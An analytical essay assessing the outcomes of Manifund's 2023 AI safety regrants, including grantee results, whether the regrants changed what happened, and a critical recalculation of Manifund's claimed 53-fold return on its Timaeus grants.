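The success rate by money depends mostly on one grant, the $400,000 for research mentored by Perez. If that grant produced what it was meant to and the other nine unresolved projects all failed, the rate would be 89%. The six smallest unresolved grants make up more than a quarter of the recipients but only 2% of the money, so their results barely affect the rate.

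At least eight of the 22 grantees posted some account of their results on Manifund, and the true number could be much higher. Manifund could easily calculate the actual reporting rate, since it has the complete list of grants and runs the pages where grantees report.

Neither Manifund nor the anonymous donor could take much account of results when judging the grants. In its review, Manifund scored the program 7 out of 10 for the large regrantors and 8 out of 10 for the small ones. It judged the projects' quality mainly by who had chosen them and why, and acknowledged that quality was one of the hardest things to evaluate. In September 2023, only about two months after the first grants, the donor had judged the program's grants somewhat better than expected.

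### A paper on disempowerment

In summer 2023, Hubinger granted $60,000 to Fornasiere and Greiner, whom Manifund's announcement called "Dam and Pietro". Fornasiere was a doctoral student in mathematics in Barcelona, and Greiner was a master's student. Manifund's *Agency and (Dis)Empowerment* describes their plan to spend six months on a paper defining what it means for one agent to take power away from another. Their co-authors would include Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens and Victoria Krakovna, with whom they later worked at Google DeepMind.

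The pair wanted definitions precise enough for developers to use in training AI systems that don't reduce people's control over their own lives. They planned to use causal models, which represent how one variable or decision affects another. They had already drafted two definitions, in which A and B can each be a person, an AI system or a group.

Under the first, B disempowers A if B could have acted differently in a way that let A make another choice and end up better off. In symbols, this is roughly the condition that some other pair of policies π′ satisfies

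U_A(π′_A, π′_B) > U_A(π*_A, π_B)

where U_A measures how well things go for A, π_B is B's actual policy, π*_A is A's best response to it, and π′_A differs from π*_A. Suppose a company closes the only bridge into town and a commuter has to take a long detour. If the bridge were open she would take the short route and be better off, so the company has disempowered her.

Under the second definition, a person is disempowered if she has to spend effort securing something she needs. Suppose a farmer guards her well all summer because a neighbor might drain it. If the water were guaranteed, she could spend the summer on something at least as good. She is disempowered even if the well never runs dry.

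The first definition seems too broad, since almost anyone could give someone else better choices by acting differently, as a shop could by charging less. The pair planned to study how the two definitions relate, and to find criteria that would identify every case of disempowerment in a causal model and nothing else.

The budget included $30,000 to support the two of them, $10,000 for three or four trips to London, and $20,000 for tax. The support money came to $2,500 per person per month, less than most of the individual researchers received. Hubinger gave them the amount they asked for. He usually funds independent research by junior people only when an experienced researcher oversees it, and this project had several. He was less sure how a mathematical definition of agency would be used, although he thought it could help build tests for agency in AI models.

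Fornasiere and Greiner later reported that they had spent three periods in London with their DeepMind supervisors, joined a larger research group on causal incentives, and reviewed the literature on agency and empowerment. They had also proposed and analyzed several definitions and connected them to ideas such as harm and control. They said they were "currently working on a submission to a high-profile ML conference".

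The grant therefore paid for the supervised research Hubinger had hoped for, and at least part of the planned work got done. In their update, the pair didn't mention the criteria or a method for training models. They wrote the update before they had submitted anything, so it doesn't show what became of the paper. The project stalled only if they never finished the paper and named no successor, and an unfinished draft in early 2024 isn't evidence of that.

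In summer 2024 Gleave gave the pair $10,000 to help them move to Montreal and work full-time on AI safety. He calculated that this would cover three months of in-person work by each of them. They were switching to theoretical research on an "AI Scientist" agenda. Gleave doubted that the more ambitious versions of the agenda were feasible, and thought the more modest ones did not address the hard parts of the safety problem. He funded the move because enough other people were excited about the agenda and the cost was low.

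The move is a good career outcome for two people who had been students a year earlier, but a donor can't learn anything about the paper from it.

### The $400,000 for computing

The largest unresolved grant began when Perez told Leopold Aschenbrenner that several alignment projects urgently needed more computing power and credits for using AI models. Aschenbrenner gave the first half of the money within days.

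Most of the researchers were junior, and Aschenbrenner wrote that much of the benefit might come from what they learned. He relied heavily on Perez's enthusiasm for the projects. He added the second half after seeing progress and hearing that they were still short of money, so the work evidently satisfied him at two months.

Perez's two aims need different evidence. Papers would show what the research found, and researchers often acknowledge whoever paid for their computing. The junior researchers' later work would show whether they learned much, although Perez had presumably chosen people who were already promising. One grant for many projects is also harder to classify than a grant for a single paper, since some projects could have stalled while others did well.

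### Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium

In 2023, regrantors Becker and Austin Chen each gave $2,500 to Elmore's campaign to halt AI development. Manifund lists Chen's payment in its record of his account and confirms in its review that the money came from his regranting budget.

Longterm Wiki puts her total on Manifund at $5,300, so the two regrantors supplied nearly all of it. Viewed alone, the project looks like a small fundraiser that led to nothing further, but it has a clear successor in PauseAI US. Longterm Wiki lists about $100,000 in donations to that organization's own Manifund project, which opened in November 2024.

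### Gleave's first two grants

Gleave granted Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,530 to write introductory material on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Timaeus uses. The grant covered six weeks of work at an annual rate of $91,260. Interest in the theory had grown quickly among alignment researchers, and Gleave thought a good guide could save many of them time. A proper literature review would also make the subject easier for other machine-learning researchers to learn.

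Farrugia-Roberts had written his master's thesis in the field, had collected a database of papers and was an experienced teacher. Gleave's doubts were mostly about the theory, which had existed for decades before machine-learning researchers became interested in it. He stressed that he wasn't endorsing it.

The grant should be simple to judge, because it had one planned output, a guide. If the guide doesn't exist, the project stalled, however well the theory has done since. If it does exist, the next question is whether newcomers use it. Timaeus's later growth doesn't show whether the grant succeeded, because a different team did that work.

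The $25,000 grant to Can Rager was riskier. He planned to work with David Bau's lab to automate the search for circuits connecting the features that sparse autoencoders find. Gleave called this an obvious next step that nobody else seemed to be taking, but he noted Rager's limited track record and described the project as "high-risk, high-reward". Gleave paid toward the top of the usual range for junior researchers, $6,000 to $9,000 a month, partly because Rager would spend some of the time in the expensive Bay Area. At that rate, the money would last about three months.

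This project would not count as stalled if Rager tried to automate the search and published an account of why it didn't work. That account would be an output, as was Lovis Heindrich's negative result on a related question.

### The small grants

Thiergart and Dalrymple received $15,000 each from Marcus Abramovitch and Hubinger for a joint project on steering AI models by changing their internal activity. Thiergart's clear explanation of why the work mattered impressed Abramovitch. By 2025 she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had become a regrantor, according to Manifund. Her role as a regrantor shows that Manifund still thought highly of her, but it is not evidence of what the project found.

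Cadenza Labs was a research group with its own approach to interpretability. Kidd gave it $5,000. He also gave $15,000 to Catalyze, whose team included Cadenza co-founder Kay Kozaronek. When Kidd explained the Catalyze grant, he cited Cadenza as evidence that Kozaronek had some experience starting an organization, but he didn't say how Cadenza was doing.

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, received $10,000 from Becker toward salaries and running costs. Longterm Wiki lists another $65,000 for it in October 2025 from ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander, so the charity evidently survived. Becker's grant can't be matched to any one result because it went toward general expenses.

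Chen gave $1,100 toward office space for AI safety researchers in Serbia and the same amount again some months later, so the project was still raising money in 2024. Becker and Chen together gave $2,950 for the neuroscience survey, about half of what it raised. Kidd gave $5,000 for policy work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), half of that project's total.

Two sentences and a link would be enough to classify nearly all of these projects. A long report on a $1,100 grant wouldn't be worth the time, and a grantee who never wrote one shouldn't be marked as a failure. In its 2023 review, Manifund considered asking regrantors to check in with their grantees every month to see where they needed help. A single question a year after each payment would take far less work and would fill in most of the dashes in the table.

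## Whether the regrant made the difference

A grantee's success after a regrant may not be due to the regrant. The regrant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the regrantor had kept the money (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but evidence such as another funder's payments can narrow down what the grantee would have done.

A small early grant can matter by letting a project start sooner, by persuading other funders to give because someone knowledgeable already has, or by paying for work that nobody would otherwise have done. Timaeus is the best case for testing all three effects, because its founder and Manifund have both written about what the regrants did and SFF published its own figures.

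### An earlier start

Jesse Hoogland told Richardson that the regrants were the team's first money for research and let it "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". The payment records fit his account. When the team posted its 2023 proposal, it had secured no other funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) table lists no money for Timaeus in the first of two batches of Lightspeed Grants, and no speculation grant, which is an advance paid before a funding round ends. The organizers of the team's earlier conference got a $20,000 speculation grant, but that was presumably for the conference. Without the regrants, the team would probably have had to wait or work unpaid until SFF finished its round.

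It is less clear how many months the team gained. Manifund dates the regrants to August 2023 and the SFF grant to some time after Timaeus's launch that October, a gap of perhaps two to four months. According to Manifund's record of his account, Hoogland withdrew the full $144,650 at once, in September 2023 or later, based on the withdrawal's approximate age. The team may have started work before then on the promise of the money.

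Manifund argues that even three months can be very valuable. It cites a forecast called AI 2040, in which the leading AI company has a lead of only three months when it fully automates AI research. But a head start gained in 2023 helps at that point only if it lasts until then. Timaeus was short of money in 2024, and other researchers independently reached some of the ideas behind its planned safety test. Timaeus probably did start earlier, but there is little reason to think that in 2026 it was still months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

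### A signal to other funders

Hoogland also said he was "pretty sure" that the public regrants had "played a significant role" in later funding from SFF and others, who could see who was backing the team and why. In 2025 Manifund wrote that public comments from Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd "likely helped" Timaeus raise more from SFF. In its 2026 post for people who want to fund their own regranting, Manifund said more firmly, but without offering new evidence, that the reasons given by Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg "were helpful public evidence".

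Timaeus had already sent similar but broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed when it posted its proposal on Manifund. The regrants therefore didn't prompt those requests and could only have influenced how people judged them.

Six recommenders judged the applications in that SFF round. Each estimated the value of giving an applicant more money, and an algorithm let them take turns allocating the funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says this generally favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. Hubinger's endorsement therefore needed to persuade only one recommender, but one who already liked the research would have been enough without it. Lightspeed's separate group of recommenders put $31,900 toward "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" in its first batch, which suggests that the subject had some support of its own.

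The signaling claim would be fairly easy to check under SFF's rules. Recommenders may publish their own ratings, including the first and final versions, so any of them could say whether they had read the Manifund page and whether it changed their mind. Unless one does, the claim depends on what Hoogland and Manifund say. Hoogland knows more about his fundraising than anyone else, but he is grateful to Manifund, which has since named him among the people it would like to give a $50,000 regranting budget.

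Public support can also discourage other funders. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Manifund's (2026) post recalled reading that SFF grantmakers were less likely to fund a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. A public regrant could have the same effect by making a project seem to have enough money. This apparently didn't happen to Timaeus, which received about three times as much from SFF and Lightspeed as from regrantors.

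### Work that would not have happened

In Manifund's own review, Richardson credited Manifund with helping Timaeus start several months sooner and with more financial security. He thought it "probable" but not guaranteed that Timaeus's other funding would have come without the regrants.

Several other 2023 grantees were in a similar position. At least six of the 22 AI safety recipients that can be traced from that year also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the second half of 2023:

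| Recipient | From regrantors | From SFF, Lightspeed and a related fund |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | $882,500 |
| MATS (two entries) | $150,000 | $1,167,300 |
| Timaeus | $143,200 | $455,400 |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | $52,000 |
| Catalyze Impact | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Holly Elmore | $5,000 | $88,900 |

Other funders gave more than the regrantors to each of these six projects. The six received about $673,000 from regrantors, roughly half of the money that can be traced. Public regrants may have helped some of them get the larger grants, but it is hard to believe that $5,000 from regrantors explains the $88,900 for Elmore. The regrants to these six most likely let the projects start earlier or gave them somewhat larger budgets. SFF had also funded most of the smaller regrantors' budgets, so some of Jaan Tallinn's money probably reached the same projects by two routes.

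Regrants to people missing from this table are more likely to have funded work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. ChinaTalk had no outside funder when Joel Becker found it. Robert Long said he would otherwise have spent his five weeks on interviews and applications, so Becker probably paid for some research that Long would have done later or not at all. But other funders might have supported some of these people without the regrants. Johnny Lin, for example, got $25,000 from Emergent Ventures soon after his $2,500 regrant for Neuronpedia.

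### How Manifund reaches a 53-fold return

In 2026 Manifund made a different case for the Timaeus regrants, borrowed from investing. It complained of "funder chicken", in which each funder tries to save money by waiting for someone else to pay. Startup investors, by contrast, compete to invest early, because an early share in a successful company can be extremely valuable.

Manifund would like donors to have a similar incentive, which it calls impact equity. This is an imaginary share in the good that a nonprofit does. In an impact market, an early donor could sell that share to a later funder and spend the proceeds on new projects. Nobody has bought or sold shares in Timaeus, but Manifund calculated what the regrantors' stake would be worth if they had owned one:

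1. Coefficient Giving awarded up to $160 million to Resolution, the organization that Timaeus merged into.
2. Manifund credits 20% of this to Timaeus, which is $32 million.
3. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023. Dividing $32 million by that gives 53.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 has therefore grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million.
5. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has regranted in total, so this one investment would pay back the whole program.

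Manifund states that it treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of equity every year. The first assumption is fair and probably works against the regrantors, because they gave before SFF did, when a real investor would have expected a lower price.

Manifund's calculation leaves out a consequence of the second assumption. Suppose Timaeus sold 20% of itself each year. Donors paid $599,700 for 20% in 2023, so Timaeus was worth about $3 million and the regrantors owned 4.8% of it. Coefficient Giving paid $32 million for 20% in 2026, so Timaeus would be worth $160 million and a 4.8% stake would be worth $7.6 million, as Manifund calculated.

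But the regrantors would no longer own 4.8%. When an organization issues new shares, everyone who already holds some owns a smaller part of the whole, which investors call dilution. Timaeus would have sold 20% in 2024, again in 2025 and again in 2026, and each sale would have left the regrantors with four-fifths of their previous share. They would end up with about 2.4%, worth $3.9 million. In general, the stake is worth

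$7.6 million × (1 − s)³

where s is the share sold each year. It falls below $5.2 million when s is more than about 12%. Since Timaeus never sold any equity, there is no true value of s to look up.

The result is just as sensitive to other choices. Only the first row below is Manifund's calculation. The rest repeat it with different inputs.

| Inputs | Value of the regrantors' stake | More than $5.2 million? |
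|---|---|---|
| 20% of $160 million, no dilution | $7.6 million | Yes |
| The same, with 10% sold each year | $5.6 million | Yes |
| The same, with 20% sold each year | $3.9 million | No |
| 20% of the $108 million base, no dilution | $5.15 million | No |
| 20% of the base, with 20% sold each year | $2.6 million | No |
| 10% of $160 million, no dilution | $3.8 million | No |
| 50% of $160 million, with 20% sold each year | $9.8 million | Yes |

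The rows for the base leave out the $52 million that is still conditional, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

Nearly all of the return also comes from this one grant. If Manifund had calculated the return in 2025 from the $1,557,000 in Open Philanthropy's records, it would have got a 2.6-fold return and a stake worth about $371,000. With Manifund's higher figure of $3.5 million for that year's grants, the stake would have been worth about $835,000. Timaeus's research can't have become ten or twenty times better in a year, so most of the jump since then came from the merger and from a funder that suddenly had much more to spend.

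### What the return measures

Manifund considers its 20% share conservative because about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus. But most of the grant will pay for computing and for people Resolution hasn't hired yet, so the number of founders from Timaeus isn't enough to determine who earned the grant.

Resolution's reasons for the merger make the credit even harder to divide. Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behavior to aim for. The AISI team's methods for supervising AI systems might help with that. If Coefficient Giving wanted this combination, neither side would have won the grant alone, so each could claim credit for all of it. But Coefficient Giving might have given Geoffrey Irving just as much with different partners, in which case Timaeus deserves almost no credit. A 20% share is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't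 rule out a much higher or lower one.

A bigger problem is that Manifund's formula uses money raised as a measure of value. A grant is a cost, and it shows only that the funder expects good work. If Resolution achieves nothing, it will have spent up to $160 million that could have gone to other safety research, but the formula will still give a 53-fold return. Investors can be wrong about a company too, but a company eventually has to make a profit or find a buyer, while a nonprofit can keep raising money for as long as funders believe in it.

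The 53-fold return also doesn't account for what would have happened without the regrants. An investor who gets a small share of a popular startup makes the same return as everyone else in the round, even if the startup could easily have done without the money. A donor in that position has changed very little. The return therefore measures how well the regrantors chose as a group, and it doesn't distinguish one regrantor's judgment from another's. Weinberg and Kidd would earn the same return as Hubinger, although they gave because of his support.

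Manifund still has a decent case for using large grants as a measure. It can take many years to show that research is useful, and experts may never agree on how good it was. Large grants come sooner, are usually public and allow very different projects to be compared on one scale. Coefficient Giving also had good reason to examine Timaeus and its partners carefully before making its largest AI safety grant.

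Manifund wants people who have "made good calls in the past" to get more money for future grants. A measure of how well people choose is useful for that, even if it doesn't show what would have happened without their grants. Unlike an ordinary list of successful grantees, it also accounts for timing. For example, Manifund considers the first donation to MATS worth "orders of magnitude more" than another donation today.

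A reader of Manifund's post suggested a simpler way to reward early donors. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, the project repays the small funder from the larger grant. Nobody would have to estimate the project's value, and small funders would have a reason to back projects that larger ones were likely to support. SFF's speculation grants already work somewhat like this, because SFF usually subtracts the advance from the final grant. If Timaeus had repaid its regrantors from its SFF money, they could have spent the $143,200 again within months, but Timaeus would have had that much less for its research unless SFF had agreed to cover the difference.

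### The tenfold return on Apollo

Manifund's figure for Apollo Research is even less certain, because it depends on Manifund's estimate that investors put in about $20 million in 2026. Apollo named ten of the investors but didn't say how much they invested. Even if $20 million is right, Apollo had at least $2.7 million from donors in 2023, so the method used for Timaeus would give about a sevenfold return. Selling 20% each year would reduce that to less than fourfold.

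Unlike Timaeus, Apollo has sold real shares, but the 2023 donors don't own any. Apollo plans to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, so its investors presumably cared about its future profits as well as its effect on safety.

A better measure would be the price the new company paid for the nonprofit's intellectual property, much of which came from donor-funded research. Apollo hasn't disclosed that price either.

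### Hits-based giving and hindsight

These estimates matter so much to Manifund because hits-based giving relies on a few great successes to make up for many failures. Suppose one funder makes 50 safe grants of $10,000, each of which does $15,000 worth of good, for a total of $750,000. Another makes 50 risky grants of the same size, of which 49 achieve nothing and one does $1 million worth of good. The second funder has done more good, even though 98% of its grants failed. But if the estimate for that one success was wrong and it was really worth only $400,000, the second funder's 50 grants together did less good than the $500,000 they cost.

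Another risk is hindsight selection, which means choosing the evidence after the results are in. The six entries among the "top hits" in Manifund's appeal cost about $740,000, or about 15% of the $5.1 million on Manifund's dashboard. More than two-thirds of the $740,000 went to Apollo and the WMDP benchmark.

Manifund disclosed that it chose the examples in its appeal from Claude's ranking, using the top five and number eight. It didn't explain why it left out numbers six and seven. A ranking like this probably favors grantees who became well known, since there is more information about them online.

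A list of the best six of 201 projects is good evidence of the regrantors' skill only if they found more successes per dollar than other funders did, or had predicted which grants would succeed. If each project had a 3% chance of becoming a notable success whoever funded it, about six would succeed by luck, and a regrantor with no special skill could publish an equally impressive list.

The regrantors' published reasons offer some evidence of foresight. Becker saw the potential in Long and ChinaTalk when he funded them, while Austin Chen had real doubts about Neuronpedia. But checking only the famous cases leaves out the grantees nobody remembers. Manifund could ask regrantors to make a numerical prediction with every grant, such as the chance that the grantee will raise $1 million from other funders within three years, and then score all the predictions.

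### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would match funded and unfunded applicants who had similar experience and asked for similar amounts, for similar work, at about the same time. The best comparisons would be applicants who missed out for reasons unrelated to their quality. Manifund had two such applicants at the end of 2023, when it ran out of money for grants it would normally have approved. Two cases are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but they would be a good place to start.

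The Long-Term Future Fund has a much larger group of rejected applicants. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50% of those it didn't reject immediately. It paid 327 grants, which implies that it turned down roughly as many applications after seriously considering them. The fund could check how those applicants' careers turned out, and an outsider could attempt the same using Manifund's public proposals.

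If 50% of unfunded applicants still work in AI safety three years later, a study comparing them with funded applicants would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rate of 70% among those funded. Manifund's 2023 program is too small for this, but all of Manifund's projects together might be enough.

Great successes are much harder to study because they are rare. If 1% of unfunded projects and 3% of funded ones became hits, the study would need more than 700 projects in each group to detect the difference. That is several times as many as regrantors have ever supported. Comparing funded and unfunded projects could therefore show whether regrants usually help people's careers, but probably not whether hits-based giving works.

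Neither Richardson's review nor the 2026 appeal compares funded projects with unfunded ones. In a comment on Manifund, Kidd wrote that he knew of very little public analysis of the impact of AI safety organizations. He partly funded a project by someone named Mikolaj to do more such analysis, and warned that it would probably be hard. Kidd acknowledged that his future as a regrantor probably depends on how well his grantees do, and he asked Mikolaj to publish the key results in a database so that others could find discrepancies.
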